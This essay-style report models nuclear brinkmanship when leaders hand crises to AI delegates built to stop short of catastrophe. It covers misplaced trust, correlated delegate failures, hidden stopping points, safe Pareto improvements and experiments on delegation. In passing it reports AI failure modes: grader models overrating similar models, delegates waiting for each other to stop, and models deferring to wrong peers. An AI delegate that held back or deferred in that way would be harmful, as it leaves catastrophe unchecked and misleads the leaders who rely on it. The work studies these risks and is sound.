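When neither leader trusts the delegates, both act as if every incident would end in catastrophe. They both stand firm in only one confrontation in ten, and the delegates then halt half of the resulting incidents. This is safer than if both leaders knew that the delegates halt half of all incidents, in which case the risk of catastrophe would be 10 per cent.

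If only one leader trusts the delegates, that leader stands firm whatever their C is. The doubter knows this and expects certain catastrophe if both stand firm, so the doubter yields unless their own C is below 1. Because the doubter yields nine times in ten, the trusting leader's mistake wins them most disputes and reduces safety only slightly.

When both leaders trust the delegates and each knows that the other does too, each understands that the rival is harder to frighten. Both are therefore more cautious than a leader who is alone in trusting the delegates, and those with a C above 7.1 still yield. Both stand firm half the time and expect the delegates to fail in a fifth of those cases, so each puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. The delegates actually fail in half of those cases, so the true chance is 25 per cent.

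The worst result comes when each leader trusts the delegates but thinks the rival does not. Each reasons that the delegates make it fairly safe to stand firm. Each also expects the rival to see this and yield, because a rival who distrusts the delegates would expect catastrophe unless one of them yielded. This reasoning would be sound if the rival did distrust the delegates. Each leader expects the rival to yield nine times in ten and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent. But because both trust the delegates, neither yields, and the true chance is 50 per cent.

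A leader can make this mistake while being much less sure that the rival is afraid. With 80 per cent trust in the delegates, even a leader with a C of 10 will stand firm if at least 50 per cent sure that the rival will yield. Without that trust, the same leader would need to be 90 per cent sure.

Powell's comparison of brinkmanship to an auction explains why the one-sided and two-sided cases differ so much. Each state bids the amount of risk it will bear. The higher bidder wins, but both states run only the risk that the lower bidder accepted, since the crisis ends when one of them quits. If only one leader trusts the delegates, that leader bids more, but the doubter's bid still determines the risk. If both trust the delegates, the lower bid rises as well. In the one-step game, as long as both leaders know each other's beliefs, the risk depends only on the more doubtful leader's belief. Raising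 that belief from 0 to 60 per cent, while the other leader's stays at 80, increases the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 12.5 per cent.

This result does not prove that one-sided trust is harmless. The two leaders in the game start out evenly matched, and one leader's open trust makes it obvious who will yield. In Powell's model of missile defence, by contrast, the adversary is probably more resolute at first, and the defences add to the danger by making it less clear who will back down. Trust in a delegate could do the same when the leader who has it would otherwise have been the obvious one to back down.

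There is also reason to expect that if one leader trusts the delegates, the other will come to trust them too. Averaged over all values of C, each leader's payoff is −0.08 when neither trusts the delegates. If only one does, that leader gets 0.65 and the doubter gets −0.93. If both do, each gets −0.88. A leader therefore does better on average by trusting the delegates, whatever the rival does, even though the trust is mistaken. But when both trust them, both do much worse than if neither had. The doubter's gain from trusting them too is small here and could disappear with other numbers, but the advantage of being the only leader who trusts them is large.

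### How two delegates combine

So far, s has been the combined reliability of both delegates. How it relates to the reliability of each one depends on whether one or both must stop to halt an incident. One is sometimes enough, as when two warships are closing on each other and either can turn away. In other incidents both must stop, for example if each side has aircraft on the way to a target and will retaliate for any strike.

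Suppose that each delegate stops nine times in ten.

| Condition | Incidents that end in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One stop is enough, and failures are independent | 1% |
| The delegates fail together | 10% |
| Both must stop, and failures are independent | 19% |

Suppose each delegate has a 90 per cent chance of stopping. If one stop is enough to prevent catastrophe and the delegates fail independently, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they always fail on the same incidents, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with one delegate. If both must stop and they fail independently, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, which is worse than the 90 per cent chance with one delegate.

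When either delegate can prevent catastrophe by stopping, a correlation of only 0.1 between their failures nearly doubles the risk, from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 per cent. When both must stop, correlation lowers the risk, because the same number of failures then falls in fewer incidents. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 19 per cent to 14.5 per cent.

Leaders who multiply the two delegates' failure rates will believe that the pair halts 99 per cent of incidents. In the one-step game, that belief makes every leader stand firm. If the delegates fail together, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the same as with no delegates. If they fail independently but both must stop to avert catastrophe, it is 19 per cent. Leaders can make either mistake even if separate tests have correctly shown that each delegate stops in 90 per cent of incidents.

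### Why delegates might fail together

In a passage on security at nuclear sites that Farnam Street quotes, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding backup components can create a common-mode error, a fault that makes all of them fail. He wrote that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". Sagan also described social shirking, in which guards rely on one another to act, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they think the system is safer. All three problems have counterparts when two leaders both expect their AI delegates to stop short of catastrophe, and in that case the leaders are the ones who overcompensate.

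Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the argument shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. A second delegate might do so too. When it takes only one delegate stopping to halt an incident, two delegates halt more incidents than one, even if their decisions are strongly correlated.

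Research on language models gives some reason to expect correlated failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

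Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Rival governments that each bought the best system available could therefore end up with systems that make similar errors, even if they used different suppliers.

The study by Kim and colleagues undermines the assumption that different developers' systems are independent, but its figures can't be put directly into the arithmetic for two delegates. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models made the same mistake when both were wrong, while the arithmetic needs the chance that one delegate fails given that the other has. They also used exam questions, which are very different from naval incidents.

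Testing could also lead leaders to overrate their delegates. When Kim and colleagues had some models grade others, the graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct. If a government used a similar model to check its delegate, the delegate's believed reliability could therefore be too high for the incidents that both models misread.

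Leaders who choose very different delegates can also find that the delegates fail to coordinate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, adapted one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unadapted models.

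Both drivers wanted to let the vehicle through, and each followed its own rule correctly. Two delegates could fail in the same way if one turns away to signal that it is stopping and the other holds still to signal the same thing. Delegates built alike are more likely to understand each other's signals, but also more likely to overlook the same danger. Similarity is therefore most harmful when only one delegate needs to stop, and may help when the two must coordinate. The experiment's general principle is more useful than its percentages, because it ran few simulations and used models that are now several generations old.

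### When each delegate waits for the other

A delegate may recognise an incident and still not stop, because it expects the other delegate to. This can happen if a leader has told it to avoid catastrophe but to give up as little ground as possible. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which one player has to make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit and each would prefer that another player make it.

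*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of whether leading AI models keep public promises, includes a version with simple payoffs. A player who volunteers gets nothing, while one who holds back gets $1 if someone else volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does. A player who cares only about the money should therefore hold back whenever the chance that someone else will volunteer is above five in six, or about 83 per cent.

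Two delegates that each stop nine times in ten are above that figure. If each knows the other's record and reasons in this way, each will wait because it expects the other to stop, and neither will stop. The leaders who each counted on the other's fear made the same kind of mistake.

Delegates that anticipated each other's reasoning would do better. In the symmetric equilibrium for two players, each holds back one time in six, so both hold back in 1 case in 36, or about 3 per cent. Adding players raises the chance that all of them hold back, to nearly 11 per cent with five. Raising the cost of failure helps a great deal. If it were $1,000 instead of $5, a player would hold back only if more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other would act. The danger is therefore greatest in the lesser incidents early in a crisis, when holding back seems to risk little and a delegate may not see what the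 incident could lead to.

Some AI models defer to others even when their own reasoning is right. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models problems along with views, supposedly from other AI systems, that favoured a wrong answer. With two such peers, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 100 to 43 per cent on a set of general assistant tasks and from 100 to 23 per cent on a set of software tasks. In one condition the model's reasoning was sound 68 per cent of the time, but its final answer was right only 23 per cent. Peers from a model's own family had a stronger effect than a mixed group.

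Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not give way in any of the tests, so not all models have this weakness. Shehata and Li studied deference to an opinion, which differs from waiting for someone else to act. The closest parallel in a crisis would be a delegate that correctly recognises an incident, sees other systems carrying on as normal, and carries on too.

A delegate that obeys its leader could still hold out for the other side to stop first, because that may be exactly what its leader wanted. An instruction to stop at a fixed level of escalation, whatever the other delegate does, would remove the waiting, but the leader would sometimes give up ground that the rival would have conceded.

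### Which results depend on the assumptions

The constant 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in the one-step game depends on spreading C evenly from zero. This includes some leaders who hardly mind catastrophe, which is implausible for nuclear war. If C is instead spread evenly from 5 to 10, the chance of catastrophe without delegates is 2.9 per cent, because nearly every leader is afraid to stand firm. It rises to 7.6 per cent if both leaders know that their delegates are 80 per cent reliable, and to 10 per cent at 90 per cent reliability. The delegates must halt more than 97 per cent of incidents before the danger drops below its original level, so accurate trust in them is harmful over almost the whole range of reliability.

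Delegates do better if leaders lose something when a confrontation is halted. In the game, they lose nothing, but in practice they might lose lives, ships or prestige. If each leader loses 0.5 and C again runs from 0 to 10, fewer leaders are willing to stand firm, and delegates that halt 90 per cent of incidents reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6.4 per cent. Leaders who instead gain something from a halted confrontation, such as keeping ground they have taken, stand firm more often.

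Making catastrophe much worse lowers its probability in most cases, but not in the most dangerous one. If C runs from 0 to 1,000 and true reliability is still 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 per cent when neither leader trusts the delegates and 0.25 per cent when both openly believe they are 80 per cent reliable. It is still 50 per cent when each leader believes this but thinks the rival doubts the delegates and is frightened, because a worse catastrophe makes each leader more certain that the rival will yield.

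That result depends on the crisis having only one step. Powell notes that in a crisis that unfolds gradually, each side learns from its rival's persistence that the rival is more resolute than it first seemed. A leader who initially expected the rival to yield should grow doubtful as the crisis continues, and could still back down. The 50 per cent figure therefore fits a crisis that moves too fast for leaders to learn this way, or one in which they explain away the evidence.

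The game also leaves out deliberate war, which a delegate that halts incidents does not prevent. Kenkel and Schram show that when some leaders would choose a full-scale war over a limited conflict, greater resolve can move the chances of intended and accidental war in opposite directions.

With C spread from 0 to 10, well-founded trust on both sides lowers the chance of catastrophe once the delegates halt more than 90 per cent of incidents. Every leader already stands firm at that point, so greater reliability can't embolden anyone else, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − s. At 99 per cent reliability it is 1 per cent, a tenth of what it was without delegates. The average harm to the leaders falls below its level without delegates only when reliability passes about 97 per cent.

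The reliability each delegate needs for a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on whether both must stop and whether their failures are independent. If one stop is enough and failures are independent, each delegate must stop nine times in ten. If they always fail together, each must stop 99 times in 100. If both must stop and failures are independent, each must stop about 199 times in 200.

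Even then, brinkmanship no longer settles the dispute, because neither leader yields, and either may start another confrontation over it. Ten confrontations with a 1 per cent risk each carry a combined risk of 9.6 per cent, almost as high as the risk from the single confrontation without delegates.

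## Whether a delegate's stopping point should be known to the rival

In the two-leader game, catastrophe was most likely when each leader trusted the delegates and thought the rival did not. Leaders could avoid that mistake by telling each other where their delegates will stop. But a rival who knows a delegate's stopping point also knows how much danger to endure to win, so each leader has a reason to keep that point secret.

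### Known and hidden stopping points

Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis escalates in steps, each with a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophe that no delegate can prevent. With the payoffs of the one-leader model, a leader will accept a total risk of up to 18.2 per cent to win. If the leader's delegate won't go beyond four steps, a rival who knows this can win by running a risk of 11.5 per cent, and so stays in. In simulated crises, opponents similarly exploited an AI model that showed restraint.

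A known stopping point helps the leader if it is high enough. Seven steps carry a total risk of 19.2 per cent, which is more than the rival will accept, so a rival who knows that the delegate will go that far yields at once. But if the rival also announces a stopping point, the leader with the lower one loses from the outset, so both have an incentive to set theirs higher. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how such a race could go wrong. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. Each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own, because checking it takes time.

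Suppose the delegate still stops after four steps, but the rival thinks it may go on for twelve. The rival does best to yield at once unless they are at least 58 per cent sure that the delegate will stop after four. A hidden low stopping point can therefore frighten the rival as much as a high one, and it makes the leader bolder. A leader who leaves the crisis to this delegate will start it if they are at least 34 per cent sure that the rival will yield immediately. If the delegate really would go on for twelve steps, the leader would need to be well over half sure.

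The rival may have a delegate with the same hidden limit and may reason in the same way. If so, both leaders enter the crisis expecting to win. They run the 11.5 per cent risk together, then both delegates stop, leaving the dispute unsettled.

Keeping the stopping point secret is also risky because a frightened rival may attack instead of yielding. Schelling wrote of a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which a surprise attack becomes likely because both sides fear one. Announcing that a delegate will never strike first would reduce that fear, but might also suggest that the leader lacks resolve. As Johnson notes, signaling both resolve and a willingness to hold back is already hard, and fast-acting machines would leave less time to clarify the message through diplomacy.

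### Whether the difference in belief can last

A leader gains most when they are sure the delegate will stop but the rival thinks it may not. With human delegates, this difference in belief could last for years, because no government can put a foreign general through a thousand simulated crises. A rival government could run such simulations on an AI delegate if it obtained the same model or a similar one.

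A few tests might be enough to make the rival stop yielding. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 25 per cent chance that the model has the low stopping point. A model with the low stopping point halts within four steps in 90 per cent of simulated crises, and a model with the high one does so in 30 per cent, so each such halt triples the odds that the model has the low one. The first halt raises the rival's estimate to 50 per cent and the second to 75 per cent, above the 58 per cent at which the rival stops yielding.

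However, the rival is testing a copy, and the leader may have given the real delegate different instructions or further training. If the rival thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the two behave alike, even conclusive tests of the copy raise its estimate that the real delegate will stop to just 55 per cent, and the rival still yields. The leader can therefore keep the advantage even if the rival has access to the model, as long as the instructions stay secret. The advantage is less likely to last through repeated crises, because a delegate that has halted after four steps on three occasions has largely revealed its stopping point.

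If both governments test similar models in similar ways, they should reach similar conclusions about reliability. A leader who is confident that the delegate will stop should therefore reconsider if the rival still doubts it. The rival may lack information, but may also have found a failure that the leader's own tests missed.

A rival may not believe a leader who reveals the delegate's stopping point. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that outsiders cannot directly observe how much autonomy a system has. Horowitz suggests an agreement to share information about autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea during the Cold War. Such an agreement would work best in peacetime, and governments might withhold information for fear of exposing their capabilities or helping a rival improve its own systems.

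### Machines that tie a leader's hands

The best-known ideas for automating a nuclear threat are meant to stop a leader from backing out. The owner of Schelling's little black box can't call off the threat, so the rival gains nothing by waiting for the owner to lose their nerve. Schelling writes, in a passage Johnson quotes, that the more automatic the device is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

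The Soviet Perimetr system is the usual real-world comparison, although Horowitz reports disagreement about how it worked and whether it was ever in full service. In most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the Soviet General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. On this description, officers still had to act on the order, so the system was less automatic than its Western nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests.

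Perimetr was meant to deter an attack by ensuring retaliation even if the leadership were dead, whereas the black box creates a risk of war every day to force a concession. Perimetr would create a risk of war only through a false detection or some other fault. A leader who trusted such a system would also have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, since they could wait without losing the ability to retaliate.

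A delegate built to stop lets the leader create a danger and still expect to get out of it, so a rival who understands the delegate again has a reason to wait. The delegate frightens only a rival who doesn't know or doesn't believe that it will stop, so secrecy helps it work as a threat. Secrecy has the opposite effect on a retaliatory device, which can't deter a rival who hasn't heard of it.

Automation may also make it easier to give way. Johnson suggests that when the danger comes from something outside the leaders' control, the crisis is less a test of will, and stepping back damages their reputations less. This would help the owner of a black box, though it assumes that people take automated threats seriously, an assumption that survey experiments have tested.

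Governments seem more likely to want a delegate that stops short of catastrophe than one that doesn't. Horowitz argues that leaders generally avoid committing themselves in advance to escalation because they want to control any use of nuclear weapons. A delegate with a stopping point appears to offer that control, so leaders would adopt it more readily than a doomsday device, but they would also be more likely to trust it too much.

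### More chance, and more confidence

Johnson argues that AI will leave more to chance in a crisis, because faster operations, vulnerable networks and false information create new ways for the crisis to turn nuclear without anyone intending it. Automating nuclear command could also weaken control over the forces. A cyberattack might stop them from firing when the proper authority orders it, and a faked attack might cause them to fire without that order.

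In Schelling's theory, leaving more to chance should make a threat more frightening. But Johnson expects leaders' illusion of control to extend to AI, with people still believing they control it even as it acts in ways they did not intend. Suppose AI raises the risk of each step in the earlier example from 3 to 5 per cent. Four steps then carry a risk of 18.5 per cent, slightly more than either leader will accept. If both leaders know this, the rival now yields to a delegate known to stop after four steps. If neither notices, the rival stays in, and both run an 18.5 per cent risk while believing it is 11.5 per cent.

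Johnson concludes that these dangers rule out any likely gain from brinkmanship. The example supports the narrower conclusion that added chance gives a leader bargaining power only if the rival sees it.

Horowitz is less sure that governments will take such risks with nuclear weapons. Armed forces want equipment that works and know that AI systems can fail in conditions they weren't trained for. A state that fears losing its nuclear forces to a first strike may still accept an unreliable system that offers speed or endurance. Horowitz therefore expects dangerous uses of AI to be less likely when states are more confident that their forces could survive an attack and retaliate.

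Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers fits this argument, as does the reluctance of senior American officials to use AI in core nuclear tasks. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation tempting. These cases are suggestive at most. Analysts disagree about how close Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, is to deployment, and Horowitz treats the whole relationship as a question for future evidence. AI could also undermine the confidence on which the argument rests if it improved surveillance enough to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, though Horowitz doubts this will be easy.

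If Horowitz is right, a state's willingness to reveal a stopping point will depend on how secure its nuclear forces are. A state with secure forces can announce that its delegate will never use nuclear weapons, because its ability to retaliate doesn't depend on the delegate. A state with vulnerable forces may fear that the same announcement would invite an attack, and may prefer something closer to Perimetr. Under the stability–instability paradox, however, secure forces make leaders feel safe enough to fight smaller conflicts.

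Horowitz also expects trust in a new military technology to be too high at first, then too low, before it matches the technology's real performance. The danger is greatest while trust is too high. Accurate trust would prevent many mistakes but, as in the earlier models, would not stop leaders from pressing harder.

### Replacing the worst outcome

Rivals might instead let their delegates bargain as before and change only what happens when bargaining fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a way to do this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it safe if this holds however the delegates would have played, so the leaders need not agree on who would have won or how likely a disaster was.

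In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a delegate. If both send armies, the payoffs are those of a mild game of Chicken, with the leader's payoff listed first.

| | Rival's delegate refrains | Rival's delegate demands the desert |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's delegate refrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Leader's delegate demands the desert** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

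Either country could also leave its army at home, but an unarmed country facing an armed one gets −5, so neither would do this alone. If both are unarmed and both demand the desert, no war follows and each gets 1. The other outcomes have the same payoffs whether both countries are armed or both are unarmed.

The two leaders therefore tell their delegates to come unarmed, but to treat a clash of demands as if its payoff were still −3. The delegates work with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If both would have demanded the desert and started a war, both still demand it, but each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes stay the same. Each instruction applies only if the other leader has given a matching one; otherwise, the delegate brings the army.

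If the delegates play the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert one time in four, so war breaks out in 1 case in 16 and each country's average payoff is 0.75. With the new instructions, the delegates clash just as often, but the average payoff rises to 1.

### Whether anyone would still yield

One objection is that both sides refrained out of fear of war, so once they know that a clash is harmless, they may demand the desert every time. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example this would do no damage, because an unarmed clash is as good for both countries as mutual restraint. A clash between armed forces would probably still do some harm, even if the delegates kept it from becoming a catastrophe. The table adds a case in which each side loses 0.5 from the milder clash.

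| Result if both demand | Cost or benefit the delegates act on | How often both demand | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, −3 | −3 | 6.25% | 0.75 |
| Harmless clash, 1 | −3 | 6.25% | 1.00 |
| Harmless clash, 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Costly clash, −0.5 | −3 | 6.25% | 0.91 |
| Costly clash, −0.5 | −0.5 | 44% | 0.33 |

Replacing war with a milder clash benefits both countries if their delegates still treat the clash as a war. If the delegates instead respond to the harm it actually does, they clash seven times as often, and both countries do worse than when war was possible.

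One leader might also cheat by secretly ordering the delegate to always demand the desert. If the rival's delegate still behaves as if a clash meant war, the cheating leader's average payoff is 1.38 and the rival's is −0.13. A rival who suspects this will refuse the arrangement.

Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out these failures by assumption. They assume that leaders can see each other's instructions and that each delegate must follow its own. Delegates cannot make commitments of their own or pass the decision to someone else. They also never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play any two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. This last condition answers the objection directly, because a delegate that meets it must try as hard to avoid the pretend war as the real one.

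Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that Chicken may not fit. In the usual story, drivers win admiration for accepting a grave risk, so a safer version might earn them less of it. Leaders who want to impress allies or voters with their nerve could also gain less from a safer contest.

Another approach keeps the delegates' incentives real. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a version of Chicken in which each player gets −9 from a crash. In the improved game each gets −2, but the other payoffs also change. A player who swerves while the other dares gets 3 instead of 1, two players who both swerve get 4 each instead of 3, and a player who dares while the other swerves still gets 5. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so every difference between outcomes is halved and the balance between daring and swerving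 stays the same. In the symmetric equilibrium of both games, each player dares one time in six.

The extra value comes from a concession that gives the other player 8 and leaves the conceding player with 0. A player acting alone would never make this concession, but here the player who receives the 8 gives some of it back. Two governments close to war would need both a concession of this kind and a way to enforce the transfer.

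DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when each side would choose to take part. In their model, leaders submit computer programs that can read each other. If the programs' original choices would lead to a bad outcome for both sides, the programs look for a better outcome that both are written to accept. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Under certain assumptions, each side prefers a program that guarantees it at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome. In the desert dispute that payoff is 0, the same as a side gets by letting its rival have the desert.

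The guarantee requires each leader to be certain that the rival will not treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. The programs must also be able to read each other exactly, which rival armed forces would be reluctant to allow. And if a clash were no worse than giving way, a leader who responded to the real stakes would risk nothing by demanding the desert. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises that the model's fallback could encourage this harder bargaining. It suggests offering the fallback only to a rival who has not raised their demands in response, though it has not yet formally confirmed that this works.

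The group's research agenda proposes two tests for whether an arrangement makes a side more demanding. The first, participation independence, requires a leader's demands to be the same as if the rival had refused to take part. The second, foreknowledge independence, requires them to be the same as if the leader had known in advance that the rival would refuse. For example, a leader who thinks the rival is likely to take part might decide to demand 60 per cent of a disputed territory, and keep to that figure even if the rival refuses. This passes the first test, but it fails the second if the leader would have demanded only 50 per cent had they known the rival would refuse.

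The second test is harder for brinkmanship. A government that expects milder confrontations may buy a more aggressive delegate years before any crisis, and inspecting the delegate's instructions would not show why the government chose it. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled which test an arrangement needs to pass. One suggestion in this literature is to give the delegate its substitute fear before deciding on demands, so that whatever sets the demands has something to lose. This would work only if the delegate set the demands itself and a leader who no longer feared the outcome could not overrule it.

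The loser must also accept the milder result. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two sides that replace a war over territory with a lottery, in which each side's odds match its chance of winning the war. A government that loses the lottery still has its army and may decide to fight. To prevent this, both leaders would have to give up the power to reverse the result. They would still be making a binding commitment, but to accept a loss rather than to retaliate.

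## Experiments in which people face or use automated delegates

The formal models assume that people fear a machine that won't stop, worry less about one that will, and press harder when they trust their own machine to stop. Researchers have tested parts of this on politicians, paid volunteers and pedestrians. Some results fit the assumptions, but several experiments found that people cooperate more when they act through machines, which suggests that AI delegates might lead leaders to act more safely than the models imply.

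### Nuclear threats that a machine would carry out

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more frightening when a machine would carry it out. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024.

All participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This warning did not explicitly threaten a nuclear attack. In a second version, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one form of this nuclear threat, Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors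 detected the NATO attack. Each member of the public read one form, while the MPs read both.

The table shows how reactions to the automated threat differed from reactions to the one under Putin's control.

| Survey | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to back down | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
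| Public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points higher | No significant difference |

In 2023, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. But that survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a human might be able to override a real system. Without the sentence, the public still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

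The MPs put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a machine was in control, but they were less willing to cross the line when a machine was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, since nobody can bargain with it. Backing down may also have seemed easier to justify to voters because the threat was so unusual. This second explanation fits Johnson's suggestion that stepping back from an automated danger damages a leader's reputation less.

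Compared with the vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not, made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending. Automating the threat added a fear of accidents but had no significant further effect on these attitudes, perhaps because alarm was already high.

These are opinions about a hypothetical crisis, and respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find this hard to prove. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that such a government would be very unlikely to share the source code and might have reason to bluff. They call the effects of 9 to 13 percentage points "meaningful but modest".

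### The opposite case, a machine that stops

Schwartz and Horowitz did not test how people react to a machine they know will stop. If people fear a threat more when no human can lose their nerve, they may fear it less when the machine is certain to stop. The effect could be large, since MPs who saw a 39 per cent chance of nuclear use under Putin's control would have much less reason to back down from a delegate they were sure would never launch.

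But people may not believe that a machine will stop. The public expected more accidents from the automated system, and the MPs may have been wary of it because they found it hard to predict. A rival with the same doubts would fear even a delegate built to stop.

A leader who knew of these surveys might therefore conclude that rivals distrust machines. In the two-leader game, catastrophe is most likely when both leaders wrongly draw this conclusion. The surveys can't show how likely that is, because people judged only an enemy's machine and might trust one more if their own government had built and tested it. The surveys also give no evidence on whether having a delegate makes a leader bolder, because nobody in them had one.

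### Delegates in groups that face a shared loss

Experiments on the collective-risk dilemma have given people delegates. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people played this game in groups of six. Each player started with 40 tokens and gave 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common fund in each of ten rounds. Players kept their remaining tokens if the fund reached 120, but otherwise there was a 90 per cent chance that they would all lose everything.

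Some people played for themselves. Others picked one of five simple programs to play all ten rounds for them, or set a program's rules themselves. Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target, as did 20 of the 23 that used programs. With so few groups, this is only weak evidence that delegation made a difference. If it made none, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

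The choice of programs is more informative, because most people avoided programs that gave nothing even though they could have left the giving to others. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation helped because people had to commit to a plan before the game and couldn't abandon it when they felt betrayed. This matters for brinkmanship because, as Pauly and McDermott argue, much of the danger in a crisis comes from leaders who react badly to provocation.

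Most people, though, said they would rather play for themselves next time than delegate. In a further test, Fernández Domingos and colleagues put three people and three programs in each group, and 11 of the 16 groups succeeded, about the same rate as for groups of people alone. In the groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people thought humans had given more than the programs, although the programs had given very slightly more.

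A larger experiment complicates the earlier results. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, recruited 460 people to play in groups of four. Each group had to reach a target of 80 tokens or face a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. At that risk, giving a fair share of 20 tokens is worth no more on average than giving nothing and taking the chance. In the first game, 59 per cent of groups with delegates reached the target (42 of 71), compared with 84 per cent of groups without them (37 of 44).

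The gap came mainly from the groups whose members could give any whole number of tokens from 0 to 4. Without delegates, 91 per cent of these groups succeeded, but with delegates only about half did. People who delegated were no more selfish than those who played for themselves, and gave something in more rounds. But they had to set their programs' rules in advance, and the groups' totals varied widely. Even when the average total was close to the target, about half the groups fell short.

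Leaders could have the same problem when they set a stopping point. If a delegate is supposed to stop exactly at the edge of catastrophe, and its errors are equally likely in either direction, it will go over the edge half the time. A delegate therefore needs a margin of safety, but a leader who is trying to win will want to keep it small.

Terrucha and colleagues also had each group play a second game without warning. In groups that had failed the first game, people with delegates gave considerably more the second time, whereas groups without delegates tended to do worse again. This is encouraging for minor confrontations that leaders can learn from, but less so for nuclear war, after which they may not get another chance.

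### Programming a machine in advance

The computer scientists Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found a similar effect in experiments with 1,225 volunteers, described in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the first experiment involved 96 people in groups of four. Each imagined riding in a car and decided ten times whether to use the air conditioning, which was comfortable but wasted energy. Those who programmed the car in advance turned the air conditioning off more often than those who decided in the moment.

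The effect persisted when people could change their program at any time. This matters because leaders would probably insist on being able to overrule an AI delegate. De Melo and colleagues concluded that programming a machine makes short-term rewards less tempting. Gratch said the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work on human intermediaries suggested that acting through someone else makes people more selfish.

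A leader who sets a delegate's stopping point in peacetime might likewise be more careful than one who decides in the middle of a crisis. This is the most hopeful reading of the experiments, but it concerns the instructions a leader gives, while the risk in the models comes from how hard the leader presses afterwards. None of these experiments let people choose how dangerous a game to enter after they had set up their delegates.

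### Whether the cooperation would carry over

The collective-risk dilemma also differs from Chicken in the players' goals. Everyone in the group wants the fund to reach its target, and they disagree only about who should pay. In Chicken, both sides want to avoid catastrophe, but each also wants the other to lose.

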